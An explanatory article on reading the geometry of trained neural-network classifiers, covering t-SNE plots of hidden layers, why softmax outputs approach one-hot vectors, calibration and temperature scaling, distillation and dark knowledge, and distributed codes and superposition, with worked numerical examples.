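# Hidden layers, one-hot outputs and t-SNE plots: reading the geometry of a trained classifier

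## Layers, activations and point clouds in a classifier

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, or its representation of that input. The final list is easy to read because it has one number per class. The lists from the earlier, hidden layers contain hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, so people often plot them to study what happens there. They run a few thousand images through the network, record the vectors at one layer, and plot each vector as a dot in two dimensions. They usually use t-SNE, a program designed to put dots close together when their vectors are near neighbours. Then they colour the dots by class. If each colour gathers in a separate patch,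 they conclude that the network separates the classes.

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2017) examined this practice. It scored each plot by its "neighbourhood hit", the share of a dot's six nearest dots that have the same colour as it, averaged over all dots. For 2,000 images of handwritten digits, the last hidden layer of a trained network scored 98.36%. But the same network scored 83.78% before training, when its weights were random, and the raw pixels scored 89.12%. Coloured groups alone are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, because images of the same digit already have similar pixels and a random network preserves much of that similarity. On SVHN, a harder set of house-number photographs, the untrained network scored only 20.94% and the trained one 67%, so most of the grouping there came from training.

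The same researchers wrote that clear visual separation "surely implies an easy classification task", while a muddled plot need not imply a hard one. They also warned that methods like t-SNE can create misleading artefacts. "Surely" looks too strong given an example in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020). Their clothing classifier often confused sandals with sneakers and sneakers with ankle boots, and many images lay between those classes in its output. The t-SNE plot of that output still showed the three kinds of shoe as separate groups, which Li and colleagues thought might be due to a badly chosen setting.

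### One image through ten classes

The input is a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, with its pixels listed row by row as a vector of 784 numbers. The network behind the digit plots above is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of a layer receives every number from the layer before. A hidden unit multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds them up, and adds a constant (the bias). It then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has four hidden layers of 1,000 units each, so each hidden layer outputs a vector of 1,000 numbers. The fourth is the penultimate layer, the last one before the final linear classifier.

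That classifier turns the penultimate vector $h$ into ten scores, one per class, which go by the name of logits:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ its bias. The softmax function then converts the logits into ten positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as class probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a trained network, the softmax output is usually close to a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The training target for each class is also a one-hot vector.

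Convolutional networks, the common choice for photographs, start with layers that slide small filters across the image, and pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The network then flattens the grid into a list of numbers, and the last few layers work like those of the perceptron. The vector lengths below come from the two designs that Rauber and colleagues trained.

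| Stage | Perceptron, digit images | Convolutional network, colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 | 3,072 |
| Earlier hidden layers | 1,000, three times | filters and pooling, then 4,096 |
| Penultimate layer | 1,000 | 512 |
| Logits | 10 | 10 |
| Softmax output | 10 | 10 |

By the logit formula, class $k$ beats class $j$ exactly where $(w_k - w_j) \cdot h + (b_k - b_j) > 0$. The boundary between them, where this expression equals zero, is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in 1,000. The final decision therefore divides the penultimate space with flat boundaries, however nonlinear the earlier layers are. A vector is classified correctly if it falls on the correct side of each boundary between its class and another, even if it lies far from the other members of its class.

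### A cloud of points in every layer

A vector of 1,000 numbers gives the coordinates of one point in 1,000-dimensional space. When N images pass through the network, every layer has a cloud of N points, one per image, in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. The 2,000 digits above form one cloud in 784 dimensions at the input, four clouds in 1,000 dimensions, and two clouds in 10 dimensions.

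*Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers* (Torralba, Isola and Freeman) describes a network as a series of geometric moves on such a cloud. Its example is a classifier small enough to draw, with two inputs and two classes. The linear layers stretch, rotate and squash the cloud. The ReLU layers move every point with a negative coordinate to the edge of the all-positive region. The goal of training is a series of moves that brings all the blue points to (1, 0) and all the red points to (0, 1), the one-hot vectors of the two classes. With $n$ units, the all-positive region takes up only $1/2^n$ of the space, so in a wide layer ReLU affects nearly everything and leaves most of the space without data.

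The individual coordinates matter less than the distances between points. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer that flips the sign of both its inputs. Every coordinate changes, but the cloud only rotates by 180 degrees, so the distances between points stay the same. More generally, any linear layer consists of a rotation, a scaling along the axes and another rotation, and only the scaling changes the cloud's shape.

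Whether two classes lie "far apart" in a layer depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Angular distance ignores the vectors' lengths and compares their directions from the origin. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) are 12.7 apart in Euclidean distance but 0 degrees apart in angle, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.4 apart but at right angles. Both measures are valid. If the biases are zero, the direction of $h$ alone determines which class has the highest logit, and its length scales the gaps between logits, so angles suit questions about which class the network predicts.

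Three image collections recur in this literature. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and no writer contributed to both sets (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). Fashion-MNIST (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) has the same format and sizes but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags, which are harder to tell apart than digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). All three are still used as benchmarks, for instance in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026).

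The split into training and test images matters for a plot as much as for an accuracy figure. Training adjusts the weights until the training points sit where their labels require, so a tidy cloud of training points may show only that the adjustment worked. Held-out points play no part in the adjustment, so they show whether the arrangement carries over to new images. On SVHN, the convolutional network of Rauber and colleagues reached a neighbourhood hit of 93.83% on training images and 85.02% on test images. Li and colleagues found a wider gap on CIFAR-10. Most training images settled at the corner of the softmax space that belongs to their class, while test images kept moving about through 99 passes over the data. If a plot's caption doesn't say which set the points come from, readers can't tell whether the arrangement holds for new images or only for the training set.

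### Separable, clustered and collapsed

"The network separates the classes" can mean several things that are often confused. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary divides them without error. They are clustered if the points in each class are closer to one another than to points in the other class. They are collapsed if each class has shrunk to a single point, which real networks approach but do not quite reach.

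If two classes collapse onto two different points, they are also clustered and separable, since a flat boundary always fits between two distinct points. But classes can be both clustered and separable without collapsing. Clustering also doesn't guarantee perfect separability, because one stray point deep inside the wrong class rules out every flat boundary but hardly changes the average distances.

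In 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 1,001 points into two classes however they are labeled, even at random, provided the points have no special alignment. Perfect separation of a few hundred training points in a wide layer is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to separate the classes. Only a test on held-out points can provide that evidence.

In a cloud of raw pixel data, classifying points by their neighbours can be more accurate than separating the classes with flat cuts. In LeCun and colleagues' results for unprocessed MNIST images, a linear classifier gets 12.0% of the test digits wrong. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each image the label of the most similar training images by Euclidean distance, gets 5.0% wrong in one experiment and 3.09% in another. So most digits have neighbours of their own class even where flat cuts fail. The difference nearly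 disappears on Fashion-MNIST, where Xiao and colleagues report a best accuracy of 84.2% for linear methods and 85.4% for nearest neighbours.

A standard measure of clustering is the silhouette score, from Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other points of its own group. Work out its mean distance to each of the other groups as well, and let $b(i)$ be the smallest of these. Then

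$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

A point's score lies between −1 and 1. A point with a mean distance of 2 to its own group and 8 to the nearest other group scores (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. A score of zero means the point is as far from its own group as from the nearest other group, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group. The score for a whole cloud is the average over its points. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so layers can be compared even when one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's.

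Rousseeuw designed the score to judge the output of clustering programs, but the formula requires only distances and a division into groups, so it also works with the classes of a dataset. If each group has collapsed to its own point, all values equal 1. Rousseeuw noted that the score suits compact, roughly spherical groups and that a high average can mislead. For example, seven coinciding points and one distant outlier have an average score of 0.88, even though the only structure in the data is that one outlier.

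The silhouette value can miss the separation between groups that are far from spherical. Suppose two classes are spread evenly along two parallel lines, one class on each, and the lines are 100 units long and 1 unit apart. A straight boundary halfway between the lines separates the classes without error. Two random points on the same line are on average about 33.3 units apart, and two points on different lines about 33.4. The averages are so close because the 1-unit gap adds little to most distances. By Pythagoras, for example, it increases a distance of 30 to only 30.02. The silhouette value is therefore roughly 0.002 for a point in the middle of a line and 0.0006 for a point at the end, so by this measure the two classes are almost indistinguishable.

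Moving the lines 100 units apart raises the score to about 0.69. The boundary separates the points perfectly both before and after the move, so a linear classifier's accuracy on them would not change.

Real activations can also be arranged like this when images within a class vary a lot in some way unrelated to the class. In the SVHN plots, Rauber and colleagues found that each digit formed two groups, one for light digits on dark backgrounds and one for dark digits on light backgrounds. They also found two training images of a 7 that the network classified correctly although their dots lay beside the group of 1s. t-SNE may have distorted both patterns, but neither is surprising for a network whose last step only has to separate the classes with flat cuts.

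The number of points matters too. With 1,000 evenly spaced points on each of the original lines, neighbours on a line are 0.1 units apart, and a point's six nearest neighbours all belong to its own class. A program that links each point to its nearest neighbours would recover the two lines as two groups, regardless of the silhouette score. With 20 points on each line, the spacing is about 5 units, and every point's nearest neighbour is on the other line. t-SNE also starts from near neighbours, so its picture of two classes can change with the number of images in the sample, even when the geometry of the classes is the same.

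## Why softmax outputs are close to one-hot

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. If one of ten classes has a logit 4.4 higher than each of the other nine, its probability is 0.9. A gap of 6.8 gives 0.99, and a gap of 9.1 gives 0.999. Training on one-hot targets keeps widening these gaps because wider gaps lower the loss, the number that training reduces.

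The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy between the target vector $q$ and the output $p$:

$$\ell = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

With a one-hot target, only the term for the correct class $y$ survives. Putting in the softmax formula gives

$$\ell = -\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Big)$$

Each exponential shrinks as the gap between the correct logit and an incorrect one grows, but it never reaches zero. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss a little further, so no finite logits minimize it, as *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) pointed out.

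If a network gives an image logits (8, 2, 1) for three classes and the first class is correct, the softmax output is about (0.997, 0.002, 0.001) and the loss is 0.0034. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_k - q_k$, or −0.0034, 0.0025 and 0.0009. Training moves against the slope, so it still pushes the first logit up and the other two down, although the network already classifies the image correctly. Doubling the logits to (16, 4, 2) would not change the prediction, but it would cut the loss to 0.000007.

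Once every training image lies on the correct side of the boundaries, multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by any number above 1 widens every gap between the correct class's logit and the others, which lowers the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that when the classes are linearly separable, gradient descent on a linear classifier sends the weights to infinity and the loss to zero. The weights grow slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. In a convolutional network the paper trained on CIFAR-10, the training loss fell roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the size of the last layer's weights grew only as $\log t$. These rates are consistent, since a gap of $\log t$ gives a loss of about $e^{-\log t}$, or $1/t$. How close a real network's outputs get to one-hot therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

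### Corners, edges and temperature

The possible outputs for K classes form a simplex, the set of all vectors of K non-negative numbers that sum to one. For three classes it is a triangle, and for ten it is a nine-dimensional figure with ten corners. Each corner is the one-hot vector of one class. Any two corners are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the cat corner is as far from the dog corner as from the truck corner.

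An image whose probability is split between two classes lies along the edge that joins their corners of the simplex, and an image split among three classes lies inside a triangular face. Both cases occur in the clothing classifier of *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly near the edges of their triangle, so an ambiguous shoe usually had its probability split between two classes. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the interior of theirs, so for some garments the probability was split among all three classes. Before training, every image was near the centre of the simplex, where each class has about the same probability.

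A setting called the temperature, $T$, moves outputs between the centre and the corners. It divides every logit before softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. At $T = 4$, the logits (8, 2, 1) become (2, 0.5, 0.25), and the output changes from (0.997, 0.002, 0.001) to about (0.72, 0.16, 0.12). A very high temperature brings any output close to the centre, and a temperature near zero brings it close to the corner of the leading class, but the order of the classes never changes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature always raises the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, unless all the classes are already tied.

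However close an output comes to a corner, it never gets there. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every class keeps some probability. A computer may round a tiny value to zero, but the formula never produces one. This makes the softmax layer different from a ReLU layer, where many units output exactly zero. A near one-hot vector only looks sparse, and its small entries contain nearly everything that the logits do. Taking logarithms recovers the gaps:

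$$\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$$

Softmax discards only a constant added to all the logits. For example, the logits (8, 2, 1) and (108, 102, 101) give identical outputs. Mattei and Loureiro show that someone with only the probabilities can still apply any temperature and get the same result as from the logits. In practice, rounding loses much more information, because the gaps between the logits can't be recovered from a printed output of (1.00, 0.00, 0.00).

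### A code that comes from the labels

A local code is a representation in which each unit stands for one item. The softmax layer has a local code because the people who prepared the training data numbered the classes and wrote a one-hot target for each. If they had numbered cats 7 instead of 3, unit 7 would be the cat unit. In the account by Torralba and colleagues, training moves the data toward these one-hot vectors. Outputs close to one-hot therefore show that training reached its target, but they don't show how the network tells cats from dogs, and they aren't evidence that the earlier layers are neatly organized.

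A network could produce nearly one-hot outputs on its training images without having learned anything useful. In a wide layer, linear boundaries can fit even random labels if there are few enough images, and larger weights then push every output towards the one-hot vector for its label.

A more direct test is to change the targets and look at what happens to the outputs. Label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced, takes a share $\alpha$ of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

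$$q_k = (1 - \alpha)\,[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class. The loss is now smallest when the gap is $\log(0.91/0.01)$, about 4.5, and any wider gap increases it. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) shows that smoothing the targets this way is equivalent to adding a penalty on large logits to the ordinary cross-entropy.

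Label smoothing moves a trained network's outputs towards the smoothed target. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared the same network design trained with and without label smoothing, measuring the gap between the largest logit and the average of the rest. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value and fewer were extreme. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), strong label smoothing shrank the range of the logits on CIFAR-10 from about 20 to about 1.2.

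Label smoothing may hardly change accuracy, however. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 that classified 86.7% of images correctly with smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 86.8% without it. An engineer can therefore choose how far the outputs are from their corners almost independently of how well the network classifies.

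The choice of loss also has little effect on most of the network. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) used nine different losses to train networks of the same design on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the networks layer by layer with a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. Most layers were highly similar whichever loss was used, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network. The format of the output can therefore change while the first two thirds stay much the same, so it is a poor guide to what happens in those layers.

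### What the small probabilities contain

The labels determine which corner an output should approach, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes when the output falls short of it. A one-hot target for a cat image assigns zero to both dog and airplane. If the network gives dog a higher probability than airplane, the difference comes from the images and from how the network generalises.

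Xu, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, compare an output of cat 0.95 and dog 0.03 with one of cat 0.95 and airplane 0.03. Both predict cat with the same confidence, and they have the same entropy if their remaining entries match. Xu and colleagues would still trust the second prediction less, because mistaking a cat for a dog is understandable but a cat that resembles an airplane is odd. They call the information in the full vector of probabilities beyond its largest entry "dark knowledge", a term they credit to Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers.

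This difference has little effect on straight-line distance. Suppose the dog entry falls from 0.03 to 0.001 and the airplane entry rises from 0.001 to 0.03. The output moves by 0.04, or 3% of the distance between two corners. The same change moves the dog and airplane logits by 3.4 each relative to the cat logit. Any method that starts from distances, such as t-SNE, can therefore give a different picture of the softmax layer than of the logits.

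Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, tested whether the small probabilities contain anything useful. In their example, a network gives a handwritten 2 a probability close to 1 of being a "2", $10^{-6}$ of being a "3" and $10^{-9}$ of being a "7". Another 2 may have the last two values swapped, so the small probabilities show which other digit each 2 resembles. Numbers this small have almost no influence on a loss, but at a temperature of 20 the 3 gets about 0.50 times the probability of the 2, and the 7 about 0.35 times, so a second network can learn from them. Training one network to reproduce the softened outputs of another is called distillation.

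On MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits, and a smaller one trained on the labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network at first got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because its bias for that class was far too low. After they raised that bias, it got only 14 wrong. They chose the new bias using the test set, so this result is somewhat optimistic. But a bias adds the same amount to the logit of every image, so it can't hold information about the shape of a 3. The network had to get that from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

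Experiments by Müller and colleagues suggest that the detailed pattern of soft targets matters, not only their softness. On CIFAR-10, students distilled from a teacher trained on one-hot targets all did better than students trained directly with label smoothing, which is equally soft but treats all wrong classes alike. When the teacher itself had trained with label smoothing, distillation was no better than training the student directly with smoothing, and sometimes worse. On MNIST, a teacher with a 0.67% error rate produced a student with 0.74%, while a teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate of 0.59% but produced a student with 0.91%. The two MNIST teachers also differed in another training technique, so the CIFAR-10 result is clearer evidence.

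Müller and colleagues explain that label smoothing pulls all examples of a class towards the same distance from every other class, which erases information about which other classes each example resembles. Smoothed outputs are therefore further from one-hot but contain less dark knowledge, so the amount of probability on the wrong classes doesn't measure how much information it contains.

The ranking among tiny probabilities is not always meaningful. When a wrong class has a probability of $10^{-9}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is also $10^{-9}$, so training barely corrects that logit. Hinton and colleagues warned that very negative logits could be noisy for this reason. In their tests with very small student networks (30 units per layer), temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which give those logits more weight. The order of the second and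 third most probable classes is therefore probably worth reading, but the order of the eighth and ninth may not be.

### Near one-hot and reliable are different things

An output of 0.997 for "cat" invites the reading that the network is right 99.7% of the time in such cases. A network for which this reading is correct is calibrated: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are right. Confidence here means the largest softmax probability. The standard measure sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

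$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident, much more so than smaller networks from the 1990s. It also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which chooses a single temperature by minimising the cross-entropy on held-out images. The table gives some of the results. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, LeNet is a small early convolutional network, and the ResNets are deep ones.

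| Network and images | ECE at temperature 1 | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| ResNet, 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ResNet, 152 layers, SVHN | 0.44% | 0.17% |

The calibration error on SVHN is low mostly because the task is easy. A network that always outputs nearly one-hot vectors has an average confidence near 1, so its calibration error is about equal to its error rate, and this network got only 1.98% of the images wrong.

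Temperature scaling moves an overconfident network's outputs away from one-hot without changing its predictions. The same network can therefore have outputs close to one-hot or far from it with the same accuracy, so closeness alone doesn't show that its predictions are reliable. Confidence is still informative, though. On CIFAR-100, a single temperature brought confidence close to accuracy in every bin, which would be very unlikely unless the more confident predictions were also right more often.

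The overconfidence has the same cause as the near one-hot outputs. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, and it becomes more confident on new images too, including those it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues found that the cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 test images rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Confidence can also grow without limit during temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out images, the best temperature is zero, which turns every output into an exact one-hot vector. A network may make no mistakes on a small held-out set by luck, and they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

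*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current vision models are often underconfident, so their outputs stay further from the corners than their accuracy would justify. As images were corrupted or otherwise shifted more severely, the calibration error of older networks rose, while that of newer ones fell even though they made more mistakes. This is plausibly because an underconfident network's accuracy starts above its confidence, so a drop in accuracy brings the two closer. If so, the lower calibration error doesn't show that the network handles such images well.

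Modern classifiers are still often overconfident, according to Mattei and Loureiro, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the problem can become more visible on corrupted images. Temperature scaling is of limited help there because it assumes that new images resemble the held-out ones, and *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that corrections applied after training have important limitations under severe shift. Some researchers change the training instead. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of corruption on corrupted CIFAR images. Label smoothing is an older option, which Müller and colleagues used to cut the calibration error of a CIFAR-100 network from 0.150 to 0.024, about as low as temperature scaling got it.

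Some images are so ambiguous that even a perfect classifier's output should be far from any corner. For example, 60% of people might call a blurred photograph a cat and 40% a dog. If the training data included the photograph many times, with labels in these proportions, the cross-entropy would be lowest at an output of (0.6, 0.4), on the edge between the two corners. The gap between the logits would be only $\log 1.5$, or about 0.4. But most datasets contain each photograph once, with a single label, so the loss is lower the more confidently the classifier predicts that label.

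*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual calibration methods also ignore disagreement between annotators, because they compare confidence with one-hot labels. It proposes adjusting the outputs to match the spread of annotators' answers instead. It also cites work on CIFAR-10S, a collection of soft labels from individual annotators. In that work, training on the individual soft labels gave better calibration than training on a single combined label per image.

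## Distributed codes in hidden layers

Each softmax unit stands for one class because people wrote the training targets that way, but nobody assigns meanings to hidden units. A photograph of a cat may activate hundreds of them, and many of the same units may respond to dogs and trucks.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local codes, such as the softmax layer's, with distributed codes. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit helps represent many items.

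A distributed code has room for far more items. Ten units that are either on or off can name 10 items locally, but they have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different patterns. The 1,000 units in a hidden layer of the digit perceptron could name 1,000 items locally, against about $10^{301}$ patterns. Hinton and colleagues made a related point about single units. A unit that is on with probability $p$ conveys

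$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, which is highest, at one bit, when the unit is on half the time. A unit that comes on for only one of 1,000 equally common classes conveys about 0.011 bits.

A hidden layer can give every item its own pattern and still leave classes that the next layer can't separate linearly. The 1986 chapter illustrates this with three-letter strings. The first letter is w or l, the second i or e, and the third g or f, and only "wig" and "leg" count as words. If one unit stands for each letter in each position, every string has its own pattern, but no linear classifier can pick out the words. Together, "wig" and "leg" switch on the same units as the non-words "weg" and "lig", so both pairs have the same total score whatever the weights. The two words therefore can't both score above a threshold while the two non-words score below it. Adding a unit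 for "wi" and another for "le" makes the words linearly separable from the non-words.

### What a distributed code gains and loses

In a distributed code, similar items can have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one item carries over to others. In the chapter's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose the pattern for chimpanzees is (1, 1, 1, 0), for gorillas (1, 1, 0, 1) and for teapots (0, 0, 0, 1). Learning raises the weight from each active chimpanzee unit to a "likes onions" unit by 0.1. The score rises by 0.3 for chimpanzees and 0.2 for gorillas, and stays the same for teapots. In a local code, learning this would change only the chimpanzee unit's weight, so the score for gorillas would stay the same.

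Distributed codes can also represent continuous quantities, such as the position of a dot in a square, more precisely than local codes. A local code with 100 units can divide the square into a 10 by 10 grid, which distinguishes ten positions along each side. Hinton and colleagues compared this with coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a large circle and the circles overlap. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. If each circle's radius is a fifth of the square's side, a line through the middle of the square crosses about 40 of the 100 circles, so the pattern can change up to 80 times as the dot moves along the line. Coarse coding fails when many dots appear close together. It also gives neighbouring positions similar effects on the next layer, which is a disadvantage when a small difference in the input should change the answer.

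The drawback of a distributed code is that a single unit's value no longer has a fixed meaning. The first unit in the ape example is on for both chimpanzees and gorillas, so distinguishing them requires the whole pattern. Hinton and colleagues saw this effect in a small network that used 20 intermediate units to produce the meanings of 20 written words and was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, without wiping out any single word. Over 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors. In a local code, removing a word's only unit would have wiped out that word.

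### Rotating a layer

Whether a code is local or distributed can depend on nothing more than the choice of axes. Take a linear layer with two units that outputs (5, 0) for every cat image and (0, 5) for every dog image, and let the next layer copy these numbers as the cat and dog logits. The first unit is a cat unit and the second a dog unit. Now multiply the layer's weights by the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

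The cat vector becomes (3, 4) and the dog vector (−4, 3), so both units now respond to both animals. To undo the rotation, multiply the next layer's weights by the transpose of $R$:

$$R^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

This turns (3, 4) back into (5, 0), and (−4, 3) back into (0, 5). More generally, if the two layers have weights $W$ and $V$, then $(VR^\top)(RW)x = VWx$ for every input $x$, because $R^\top R$ is the identity. Both versions of the network therefore have the same outputs and the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to expect training to find the one with a cat unit and a dog unit. The cat and dog vectors are also 7.07 apart in both versions.

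The trick no longer works if a ReLU is added between the two layers. The ReLU changes the rotated dog vector (−4, 3) to (0, 3), which the next layer turns into a cat logit of 2.4 and a dog logit of 1.8, so the network would classify every dog as a cat. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the directions of the units' axes matter. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a layer with such a function as having a "privileged basis". They say this makes single units more likely to be meaningful but doesn't guarantee it. Without such a function, there is no reason to expect a layer's features to line up with its units.

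Even with ReLU, some weight changes alter distances in a hidden layer without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 makes its output 100 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 cancels the effect on the next layer. In the earlier example, the two classes lie on parallel lines of length 100, a distance of 1 apart. If one hidden unit gives the position along the line and another is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, rescaling the second unit this way increases the distance between the lines to 100. The silhouette score rises from almost zero to about 0.69, although no prediction changes. Distances between classes in a hidden layer therefore depend partly on the scale of its units, which the network's function doesn't determine.

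### Selective units and superposition

Many codes fall between the two definitions. If exactly three of 1,000 units are on for each item, the code is sparse, but it allows about 166 million patterns, and each unit takes part in many of them. A unit may also be selective, responding only to cats, while 50 other units respond to cats. The code for cats is then spread over 51 units, and removing one would probably do little harm. Finding such a unit therefore doesn't show that a layer has a local code.

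Gurnee and colleagues searched for selective units in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers on a layer's activations to detect over 100 properties of the text, such as whether it was Python code, and limited how many units each classifier could use. When the limit was one, the classifier had to rely on the most useful unit. In the middle layers, some properties, including Python code, seemed to have their own unit. In the early layers, many units responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and detecting one phrase took a combination of several units. Larger models needed fewer units per property on average, though this varied by property.

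These results come from fairly small language models, so they are weak evidence of how common selective units are in image classifiers. But selectivity is hard to prove in both kinds of model. If the test data contains only people's names, a unit that responds to politicians looks the same as one that responds to anything political. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that they couldn't prove that a unit responds to only one property. A claimed cat unit is doubtful for the same reason until someone tests it on foxes, fur coats and the sofas that cats sit on.

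Superposition is a harder case, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog's head". A single unit can represent two features if they rarely occur together. For example, the unit can compute $h = x_1 - x_2$, where neither feature is ever negative, and the next layer can estimate the features as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, the estimates are 0.8 and 0. If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, they are 0 and 0.5. Both pairs of estimates are correct. The estimates are wrong only when both features are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs if each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs.

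Small networks learn arrangements of this kind. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes experiments by Nelson Elhage and co-workers, who trained networks to squeeze many artificial features through fewer hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, or the network had no ReLU, it kept the most important features and dropped the rest. When features were rare and the network had a ReLU, it kept more features than it had units. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ in the hidden layer, its share of a dimension is

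$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

For the single unit above, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, so each feature has half a dimension. Three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have two thirds of a dimension each.

Superposition can't be undone by rotating the axes. Rotating the cat and dog layer back gives each animal its own unit, but no rotation can give three features their own axes in a two-dimensional layer. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead of units. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list that may contain many more directions than the layer has units. These directions need the same selectivity tests as single units.

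### How many dimensions a layer uses

A layer of 1,000 units needn't spread its points over 1,000 dimensions. One measure of how many it uses is the participation ratio. It starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the participation ratio is $n$. If one of the $n$ is smaller than the others, the ratio lies between $n - 1$ and $n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of a matrix's rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue in full. A set of 50 images can't give a ratio above 49, however wide the layer is, because 50 points vary in at most 49 directions.

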